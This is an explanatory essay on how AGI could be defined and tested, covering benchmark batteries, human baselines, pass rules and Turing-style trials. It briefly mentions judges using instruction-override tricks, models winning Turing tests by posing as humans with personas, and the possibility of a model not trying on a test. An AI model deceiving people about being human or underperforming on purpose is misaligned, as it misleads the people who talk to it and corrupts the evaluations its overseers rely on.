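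A more familiar objection is that developers can train a system for the tasks on a published list. *A Definition of AGI* recommends that testers rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones, which should catch a system that has memorised the answers. It won't catch one whose developers have collected a million examples of every kind of task on the list. Arguably it shouldn't, because a system trained to find typos does have that ability. But success on the listed tasks is also some evidence of a system's abilities on other tasks, and much of that evidence is lost if its developers have trained it on each item.

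In August 2026, the definition's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it did not show how close later models had come to 100 per cent. In October 2025, the authors had thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew up their list from neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

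- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between approaches

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones. The group hypothesizes that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

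This list differs from the other list of ten in content as well as labels. Speed makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed, but they don't count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and his co-authors divide it among common sense, recognising facial expressions and working out what other people know. Both groups started from serious research on human cognition, but a system could still look stronger on one list than on the other without either group having made a mistake.

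Burnell and colleagues also set criteria for the test tasks. Besides being held out and independently verified, each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure shows where the weakness lies. The tasks should range in difficulty from easy for people to the limit of human ability. Their format should vary too, because a quirk of presentation can raise or lower scores for people and machines alike. A battery of only multiple-choice questions, for instance, might partly measure skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

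The evaluation then has three stages. The testers give the system a broad set of tasks for every faculty, give the same tasks to a large and representative sample of adults, and work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a cognitive profile that compares the system with people. For example, a system might outperform 95 per cent of people at memory and 20 per cent at social cognition.

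The group interprets a score below the human median in any faculty as a significant weakness, and a score above the median in all ten as a sign that the system is likely to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The group says "further scrutiny would be required" even then, because no practical sample captures everything that people can do. If one adult in 10,000 has some unusual skill, a sample of 1,000 people has about a 90 per cent chance of including nobody who has it.

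A percentile for each ability can also hide failure on a single task. Suppose the score for learning combines 20 tasks, and a system beats nearly everyone on 19 of them but, like the imaginary Osprey, can't get better at a card game. It might still reach the 99th percentile for learning, but that one failure would disqualify it under the rule Legg gave Fry. Ten percentiles hide less than a single total does, but testers who wanted to apply Legg's rule would still have to check the individual tasks. The framework sets no pass mark.

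### From a framework to actual tests

The DeepMind paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Profiling real ones required tests, which the group judged to be scarcest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues therefore announced a hackathon with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had a month to design a benchmark for one of those five faculties. Half of the $200,000 in prize money was for the two best entries in each track, and half was for four grand prizes.

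Turn Bench, a set of simple games, was one of the winners in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, describes two sets of games. In one, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes halfway through. The model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, then notice when the pattern reverses. Some leading models struggled with these battles, though all five of the designer's human testers found them trivial.

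This is the kind of gap that a battery should contain, although five people are not the large, representative sample that the framework asks for. Other entries measured models against a different standard. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models assign employees to shifts and software computes the best possible schedule for comparison. The models averaged 81.5 out of 100 on small problems and 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with a perfect score on the small problems and 53.8 on the large ones. But the biggest schedules have 3,360 slots, and few adults could fill those well by hand, so a low score may not count against a system. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, ranked seven models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 first at 0.58. The ranking doesn't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is above or below a typical adult.

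*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI had written another winning entry. An AI-written entry could still be a good benchmark, but the complaints suggest that a prize is no substitute for the independent checks that Burnell and colleagues want.

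A full profile of a real system would need good tests for all ten faculties and a large group of people who had taken them. No one appears to have published such a profile yet.

DeepMind has also released Humanity's First Exam, a more finished battery with a narrower purpose. Oran Kelly, a co-author of the framework, announced it in November 2026 (Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The exam tests how reliably models answer 544 easy questions about text and images. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four variants, and DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private (Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

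The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When DeepMind counted a family only if the model got all four variants right across repeated attempts, their average fell to 85.6 per cent. On a looser measure that allowed several tries, all five reached 100 per cent. So these models seem able to do every kind of task in the exam, though not every time. Occasional random errors would produce roughly this result, since a model that gets each question right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four in a row right about 89 per cent of the time.

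People also make mistakes, so testers would need to score humans by the same strict rule before treating such failures as a gap between them and the models.

### Whether human tests work on machines

A short test of memory for words or digits is useful to psychologists because people who do well on it tend to do well on other memory tests. Decades of data support that inference, but all of the data come from people. Abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in a machine, and if they aren't, a machine's score on a short test would be little evidence of how it would do on other questions.

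GPT-5, for example, got all four points for transcribing speech but none for phonetic coding, which includes deciding whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who can transcribe a lecture can normally recognize rhymes too. If the testers had assumed the same of GPT-5 and left out rhymes, they would have credited it with an ability it lacked.

Machine abilities are somewhat related to one another. *A Definition of AGI* cites Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that AI systems' capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in their initial training. But this shows only that bigger models tend to be better at many things, not that their abilities divide into the same categories as ours.

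*Designing Games for LLMs*, by the designer of Turn Bench, raises similar doubts. It notes that plenty of evidence links people's test results to success at work, but little such evidence exists for language models. A model's score also depends on how well the prompt draws out what it can do, so a low score might reflect a poor prompt or even a model that isn't trying. The designer wants benchmarks either to match real use closely or to give stable results when the prompt and context change, and admits that Turn Bench does neither.

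Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI systems, and they expect those systems to develop abilities that the taxonomy doesn't cover. They name construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, as one of the main sources of uncertainty in a profile. They defend the taxonomy by saying that it describes what a system can accomplish and makes no assumptions about how. They also call for research on how each faculty relates to performance in the real world. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a more practical answer. They test many narrow abilities separately, which is how they found GPT-5's trouble with rhymes.

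This objection weakens the evidence from passes more than the evidence from failures. If a typical adult can tell whether two invented words rhyme and a system can't, the system has failed to match people, whether or not "phonetic coding" corresponds to anything inside it. Legg's definition concerns tasks, so testers can record the failure without a theory of how the machine works. But a pass on ten rhyming questions supports a conclusion about other kinds of listening only if the machine's abilities correlate with one another as ours do. Human taxonomies are still a sensible checklist for covering a range of tasks, but testers will need more tasks for each ability than a psychologist needs for a person.

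### Memory or a notebook

Tools make it harder to tell which ability a test has measured. *A Definition of AGI* uses the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. A model without long-term memory can reread a huge transcript every time it answers, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. The paper argues that such workarounds create an illusion of generality. Its own rules on tools vary by test, with search turned off for common sense and on for current affairs.

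Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system. They care about how well it keeps track of information over time, and they deliberately take no view on how its memory should work.

The two approaches can give different verdicts on the same behaviour. Suppose a system saves an address to a file in the morning and reads it back in the afternoon. If the file is a built-in part of the system, Burnell and colleagues could count this as memory, provided the people in the baseline were allowed a notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call it a contortion. A similar disagreement arose over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model, whereas a tester who evaluates whole systems would attribute it to the combination.

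Longer tasks may let testers avoid part of this dispute. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rereading a transcript fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, testers don't need to ban rereading, because a long enough task will expose the weakness. Writing down everything one learns in a month of working with a difficult colleague is much harder than keeping an address in a file. If a system could take notes that good, it would be hard to say what its memory lacked.

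## What counts as human level

For any test battery, the testers have to decide which people the system must match and how consistently. "Human level" can mean several standards, and a system can meet one while falling well short of another.

### Which people

Legg sets the bar at the typical person. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult, but requires only abilities that such people commonly have, not their combined knowledge. Burnell and colleagues would sample only adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real situations often require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

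OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The charter doesn't specify which humans, but presumably it means the people who do the work for a living.

Suppose one task is to find 20 errors the testers planted in a small firm's accounts. Suppose also that a typical adult finds 6, the median adult with an upper secondary education finds 8, a well-educated adult finds 12 and a working bookkeeper finds 18. A system that finds 10 does better than the first two and worse than the others.

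That still doesn't settle whether the system is an AGI. Under OpenAI's definition, it could be very bad at bookkeeping and still qualify, because the charter specifies only "most" work. Under Legg's definition, a challenger might not be able to use the task at all, because if ordinary people miss 14 errors out of 20, checking accounts is arguably not something people can typically do.

The economic bar also has problems. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Position* (2023) that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. Marcus objects in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that developers could replace each job with its own specialised system and never build anything general.

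People who choose different bars often want to know different things. Legg told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that he thinks of AGI as a point in history when machines join a similar category to us. Reaching that point needn't revolutionise the world, he said, since a typical person won't invent the successor to quantum theory. A government worried about unemployment would learn more from the economic bar.

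Others doubt that people are the right standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialise. This is a reasonable objection to AGI as a research goal, but it matters less for certification, because a test can compare a machine with people without assuming that people can do everything.

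### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues hoped to fit many of these definitions on one scale, Levels of AGI. It separates performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A chess computer can have the highest performance but almost no generality.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
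| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

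A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT Competent at some things, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at the majority of tasks, so they called it an Emerging AGI. They thought Legg's definition of AGI best matched Competent AGI and OpenAI's was closer to Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher.

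"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. The paper would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a program that knew five words of Portuguese would rank above the median person on the scale, because most people in the world know no Portuguese.

But the restriction also makes the bar much higher than it looks. Nobody matches the median Portuguese speaker at Portuguese, the median programmer at programming, the median tax lawyer at tax law, and so on through most human skills. If the tasks included such specialities, a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any person ever has. It would match Legg's typical person only if the testers kept to skills that nearly everybody has.

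Morris and colleagues leave the choice of tasks open but ask for a broad range that includes learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. The tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if that makes them harder to score automatically. Since no one can list everything a general system might do, they want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for generating and agreeing on new tasks.

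They also anticipate Legg's challenge stage, but not quite consistently. They write that one can show a system is not an AGI at some level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Yet they expect the share of tasks needed for a pass to be very high but "probably not" 100 per cent, which would allow a few failures.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality separately, in five steps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticise the original scheme for treating a system as either narrow or general. The criticism is fair, because a system that can do 40 per cent of what people do is neither a chess computer nor an AGI, and testers with only two categories would have to group it with one or the other.

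### Passing every task

Morris and colleagues defend a pass mark below 100 per cent partly by observing that individual people are also inconsistent, yet generally intelligent. A simple calculation strongly supports this argument. If a person succeeds at each task 99 per cent of the time and her lapses are independent, her chance of passing 1,000 tasks in a row is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

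The choice between "most" and "all" can decide whether a system passes. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post in which ARC Prize announced that GPT-6 Astra had surpassed human performance on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. That result would satisfy a rule requiring most levels but not one requiring all of them.

One remedy is to count only failures that recur. If the person above gets a second try at any task she fails, she will fail both tries about once in 10,000 tasks, and her chance of passing all 1,000 rises to about 90 per cent. A system that can't do a task will still fail it on both tries. But most people also have a few lasting weaknesses, such as being unable to read a map, and retries don't help with these.

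So the testers could also tolerate some lasting failures. An overall pass mark of, for example, 98 per cent would be risky, because all 20 permitted failures might fall in one small area. It would be safer to divide the 1,000 tasks into ten abilities of 100 tasks each and require 95 passes in every one. Our 99 per cent person would meet that rule more than 99 per cent of the time, even without retries, while a system that lacked a whole ability would fail. A system with a gap that affected only five tasks could still pass.

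The challenge stage also needs to tolerate some failures. Six clever people who spent two months testing any ordinary adult would surely find something that most people can do and she can't. Under the rule that one such failure disqualifies, she would not count as generally intelligent. A fairer rule would disqualify a system only if its failures were more numerous or more serious than those a similar search would find in a person.

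A pass rule based on medians can also be stricter than it sounds. Half of all people are above the median in any one ability, but if ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all of them.

Scientific American notes that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, although psychologists disagree about why. Suppose every pair of the ten abilities has a correlation of 0.5. We can then treat each of a person's scores as the sum of a general part, shared by all ten scores, and a specific part, unique to that ability. All these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centered on zero. The person is above the median in everything when the general part with its sign reversed is lower than all ten specific parts. These are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely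 to be the lowest, and the chance of being above the median in everything is one in 11.

About one in 27 people would pass if the abilities had a correlation of 0.3, and one in two would pass if they were perfectly correlated. Correlation therefore raises the pass rate well above one in 1,024, but at any plausible correlation most people would still fail.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the human sample, which is true of each ability taken separately. However, a system just above every median would beat a person in all ten abilities only if that person was below the median in all ten. If the correlation between abilities is 0.5, that is one person in 11.

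Testers can first try whichever rule they prefer on a group of ordinary adults who did not supply the baseline. If most of them fail, the rule requires more than typical human performance, and the testers can relax it before any system takes the test.

### How to measure people

All of this depends on knowing how well people do, which testers often don't. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 papers that introduced tests in which a model answers questions about images. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took part. Only one stated a time limit. The audit treats this as a gap in documentation, not as evidence that the studies were careless.

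To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues asked people questions about 960 images. In one condition, the image appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards. In the other, people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Their accuracy was 67 per cent in the first condition and 81 per cent in the second. Of the 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the human score from the first condition and 6 beat the score from the second.

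The answer format also affected people's scores. Their accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when Kang and colleagues restored the original options to questions they had cut down to two. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, with the question first and no time limit on viewing. Where an answer depends on fine detail, they would also let people zoom in or see the image at full resolution, because models often answered correctly where most people had failed, mainly on tests with tiny details in large images. Those people may have been unable to see the details on their screens.

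Many baselines are also small. *AwarenessBench* (2026) recruited 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. With 12 people, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the third-lowest score to the third-highest, whereas with 1,000 people it runs from about the 47th percentile to the 53rd. Estimating high percentiles requires especially large samples. A random group of 36 has only a 30 per cent chance of including anyone from the top 1 per cent, so it would be of little use for deciding whether a system was a Virtuoso.

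Even a large sample may not represent typical adults. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants, from a prequalified pool of fact checkers with experience of testing AI models. Such people may well give careful answers, but they aren't typical adults. A study that recruits more widely can still lose participants. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) recruited 162 people to solve 100 puzzles and kept 104, who got 90.5 per cent right. If the other 58 tended to find the puzzles hard, the typical recruit would have scored lower.

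The researchers may select the tasks as well as the people. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and that ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This was meant to show that people can complete the games, and it does. But two people out of ten is too few to show that people typically can, so a certifier who used the games in Legg's procedure would have to look up how many people had finished each one.

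A human baseline also depends on the time, attempts and pay that participants get. The puzzle study gave people two minutes per puzzle and up to four answers, with feedback after each wrong one. In a follow-up on variations of the puzzles, between 11 and 24 per cent of the correct final answers came after at least one rejected attempt, so a model that gets only one attempt has a harder test. The main study paid $12 plus 10 cents for each correct answer, which gave people a reason to try. But *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of experiments in which people make decisions with AI assistance, found that 41 of 88 papers mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Most researchers who reported a rate of pay gave no reason for it. Bored participants who get the same money for guessing will make the baseline too low, and the system will look better than it should.

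Baselines also differ in the tools they allow. AwarenessBench let people use a calculator and a dictionary but no search engine or chatbot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity* let them use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. The second approach may be more realistic, but it is circular for certifying AGI, because the "human" score partly measures what AI can do. Morris and colleagues make the choice depend on the task. They note that comparing a self-driving car with drivers who have no modern safety aids would not tell us much about whether the car is safe enough.

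People and AI systems can't always be tested under identical conditions. Language models, for example, take in text directly, whereas people have to see the letters. Burnell and colleagues suggest that taking in text directly could count as an easier version of reading, and ask that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page.

A certifier can at least publish the conditions of the human test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. It also asks for any important differences between the human and AI tests, and for an explanation if there is no human baseline. These details would not fix a poor baseline, but they would let readers see which people the system had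 beaten and under what conditions.

### Whether Legg lowered the bar

In 2022, Marcus proposed defining AGI as any flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He says that Legg and Ben Goertzel, who had helped to popularise the term, both approved the definition. (Marcus later dated it to May 2023, but he published his related *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* on 31 May 2022.) When Legg wrote in a 2023 post that a system need only beat the typical person on "virtually all" ordinary cognitive tasks, Marcus accused him of lowering the standard, comparing the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

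Marcus's main argument is an analogy between AGI and calculators. Humans are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human, because we expect it to be right every time. He thinks an AGI should likewise do what we ask or have the wisdom to decline. He adds that two of the five tests in a bet he had offered Elon Musk were beyond ordinary untrained people, and that the field had generally thought his criteria reasonable.

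The charge seems too strong. "Comparable to human intelligence" leaves open which humans are meant, and a typical person is a natural reading. The two harder tests suggest that Marcus had a higher bar in mind, but he doesn't say that Legg had adopted them. The calculator argument is about what makes a tool worth buying, whereas Legg was asking when a machine counts as generally intelligent. A person can be generally intelligent and still make mistakes in long multiplication.

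Marcus has a better point about reliability, which his definition mentions and Legg's post does not. A system that can do a task once may not do it dependably. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only for about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. Legg's standard can accommodate this if the testers repeat each task and compare the system's failure rate with people's. If they accept one success, they will certify something less reliable than a person, as Marcus feared.

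Legg's standard has stayed much the same since 2023. In his interviews with the Dwarkesh Podcast that year and with Fry later, he said a system must match typical people across the whole test suite, and that people must then try and fail to find a gap in its abilities. Of the three statements, only the post allowed a few failures, because it said "virtually all". He conceded to Fry that perhaps he should have defined AGI when he proposed the term.

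Marcus has since faced the same accusation in reverse. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester complains that Marcus helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then moved the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. This doesn't clearly show that Marcus changed his mind either, since his 2022 tests already went beyond what most people can do. But a system could meet the definition he co-wrote and still fail those tests, so he would have to say which he considers decisive.

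## Tests in which human judges choose the tasks

The alternative to a fixed battery is to let a person choose tasks during the test, an idea much older than the term AGI. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, to replace the question of whether machines can think.

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. The person tries to help the judge, and the machine tries to mislead. Turing liked the question-and-answer format because it seemed suitable for bringing in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. A developer can't train a machine on the list of questions beforehand, because the judge chooses them during the test.

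Turing's sum also shows why the game is an awkward test for AGI. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. A machine that gave the right answer at once would probably be recognized as a machine. Turing's judge can therefore also identify a machine by what it does too well, whereas Legg's challengers look for things it can't do.

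Organisers of Turing tests have often misread Turing's criterion for passing. Turing first described the game with a man pretending to be a woman, and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's part. He separately predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion. The University of Reading used the forecast as the pass mark in 2014, when it announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) says this may have made the judges more forgiving.

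### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The best-known recent trial took place at the University of California San Diego. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe 1,023 games, whose results they first released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific. Each participant judged four rounds and was the human player in four others. The judge chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human.

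Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human and background such as recent news. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

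| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Judges who couldn't tell the machine from the human would pick the machine as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges picked it in 73 per cent of its games overall, more often than they picked the actual human.

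That is impressive imitation, but two results in the table are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of general ability. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it would score far higher on almost any battery of cognitive tasks. GPT-4.5 roughly doubled its win rate when it was given a persona, although the persona added nothing to its ability in mathematics or planning.

The judges also asked few questions. The median conversation had eight messages, enough for about four questions to each player. If a system failed on one in 20 of the questions a judge might ask, four questions would expose a failure only about 19 per cent of the time, and the judge would still have to realise that a person wouldn't have failed. Conversations this short would never reveal a weakness like that of the imaginary Osprey, which couldn't get better at a card game over a week.

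Most judges did not use their freedom to probe many fields. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, though Jones and Bergen note that better judges may have favoured these tactics. Judges also tended to be right when they decided that a player was human because it didn't know something. Judging this way rewards a machine for hiding what it knows, which is the opposite of what a test for certifying AGI should do.

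Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the models won by superficial tricks. To win, a machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game, so they argue that such tricks alone aren't enough, though superficial slips can make it lose. That seems a fair defence of the result as evidence about humanlikeness, which is how they suggest interpreting it. Bergen was blunter in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would.

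Results also depend on the judges. Llama with its persona beat the human in 65 per cent of games with online workers but 45 per cent with undergraduates, who may have been able to ask about campus life or current slang. Jones and Bergen counted both results as passes because neither was significantly below 50 per cent. This rule makes a small trial easier to pass than a large one. A system whose true win rate was 40 per cent would pass more than half the time in a trial of 50 games, but almost never in a trial of 500. GPT-4.5's passes don't depend on this rule, because its win rates were significantly above 50 per cent with both groups.

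### Giving the judges more time

Temtsin and colleagues ran a stricter version, with no time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, to get the comparison Turing had asked for. Judges took an average of 14 minutes to decide which was the person and which was GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 out of 37 were right. In the other game, only 16 out of 37 correctly identified the man and the woman, so the men fooled judges much more often than GPT-4-Turbo did.

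Temtsin and colleagues ran ten games in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times, and found no relation between how long a game lasted and whether the judge was right. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) nevertheless credits the extra time for the judges' success and recommends even longer tests with voice and video. Other features of the games may have helped the judges. The instructions told the model to write in formal language and keep its answers to two sentences, unlike most students when they chat, and the judges belonged to the university that the model was pretending to attend.

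Jones and Bergen later tested the effect of time by making every game last 15 minutes, which is within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues recommend for comparing a machine with chance. Conversations now had a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 with the persona won 59 per cent of its games and Llama 56 per cent, while ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fell to 17 per cent.

A harder trial would need better judges as well as more time. Jones and Bergen suggest, but didn't try, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying for correct answers, letting judges practise with feedback and extending the conversation to several hours. Hiring people who know about language models may not be enough, because such knowledge didn't predict accuracy in any of their studies. Teaching judges the tactics that seemed to work might help more.

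In one of the largest trials, described in *Who are you?*, more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran another, reported in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. They fixed six tasks in advance, including captioning images and estimating colours, so the judges did not decide what to test. Trials of this size can measure very precisely how human a system seems, but they don't make it much more likely that someone will think of a question nobody has asked before.

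### The Adversarial Game

Three newer proposals keep the judge's freedom to choose tasks but no longer require the machine to pass for a person. The boldest is the Adversarial Game, proposed in *How to benchmark AGI*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The system plays against people, and it is an AGI "if and only if it can consistently win". The paper says that earlier definitions of AGI are special cases of the game and that performance in it is easy to measure under some standard assumptions.

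The abstract doesn't set out the moves, but in a simple version of the game, a person could set a task each round, and the system would win if it did the task at least as well as a human opponent. Turing's test would be the case in which the task is always to seem human, and a fixed battery would be the case in which the person has to choose from a list. The game has the same advantage over a battery as Legg's challenge stage, since players who want to win will choose tasks they think the system does badly.

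The "if and only if" claim depends on what "consistently" means. Suppose 100 people play and only four of them think of a task the system can't do. If winning 95 games counts as consistent, the system passes with 96 wins. Under Legg's rule, it would fail if even one person found such a task. One remedy is to let the players share what they found and play again. All 100 would then know of a task the system can't do, and the system would lose nearly every game.

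A contest in which one side sets the problems also invites unfair ones. *How to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example "What number am I thinking of?" It argues that banning private information would be futile, because a player could instead multiply two huge prime numbers and ask for the factors. Only the person who chose the primes can answer easily, and that advantage has nothing to do with intelligence.

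That may be too pessimistic for a test of AGI, whose tasks must be ones that people can do. The organisers could give each disputed task to another person under the same conditions, and throw it out if that person fails too. This would rule out both examples. The other person would have to be a stranger, since a friend might know what the player had for breakfast. For certification, the organisers would need a group of strangers, as the arbiter did for Osprey's card game. If the task takes a week, as the card game did, settling one dispute could take longer than the rest of the match.

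Nobody appears to have reported a match of the Adversarial Game, so it is unknown how often people would disagree about whether a task was fair.

### The Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is more specific about what the tasks should be. His Turing-AGI Test, which Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed in January, is about work:

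1. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, without revealing it to the system or its developers.
2. The test subject, which is either the system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom.
3. The subject does the work and gets feedback along the way. In Ng's example, it trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls.
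4. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng says that developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed set measures only a small part of intelligence. An undisclosed job is harder to prepare for. It also tests abilities that short questions tend to miss, such as learning a procedure and still following it two days later. Osprey might well have failed such a job even if no challenger had tried to expose its weaknesses.

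The test also removes the reward for imitating humans. Ng recalls that in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, simulating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. He wants to measure useful work instead. This works best if the judge scores results, such as whether the callers' problems were solved. If the judge scores a general impression, knowing which subject is the machine might bias her, but hiding it would require the machine to sound human on the phone, so the test would again reward imitation.

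A more serious problem is that one job is a tiny sample. A system might be excellent at call-centre work but hopeless at planning a conference, so two judges who chose those jobs would reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (McPherson, 2021) makes this objection to tests based on a single task. It also mentions an older proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson to measure the percentage of human jobs that machines can do. Ng could combine this idea with the single-job test by having many judges each design a different job.

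That would be expensive. Comparing the system with ten professionals in each of 20 five-day jobs would take 1,000 working days of human labour. Even if the jobs were a random sample and the system passed all 20, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14 per cent. McPherson prefers batteries partly because of the expense. He complains that tests with human judges are slow, costly, subjective and hard to repeat, whereas a computer can mark a battery the same way every time. He is right about the cost, but his preferred batteries consist largely of formally defined puzzles, which would not show whether a system can handle an angry caller.

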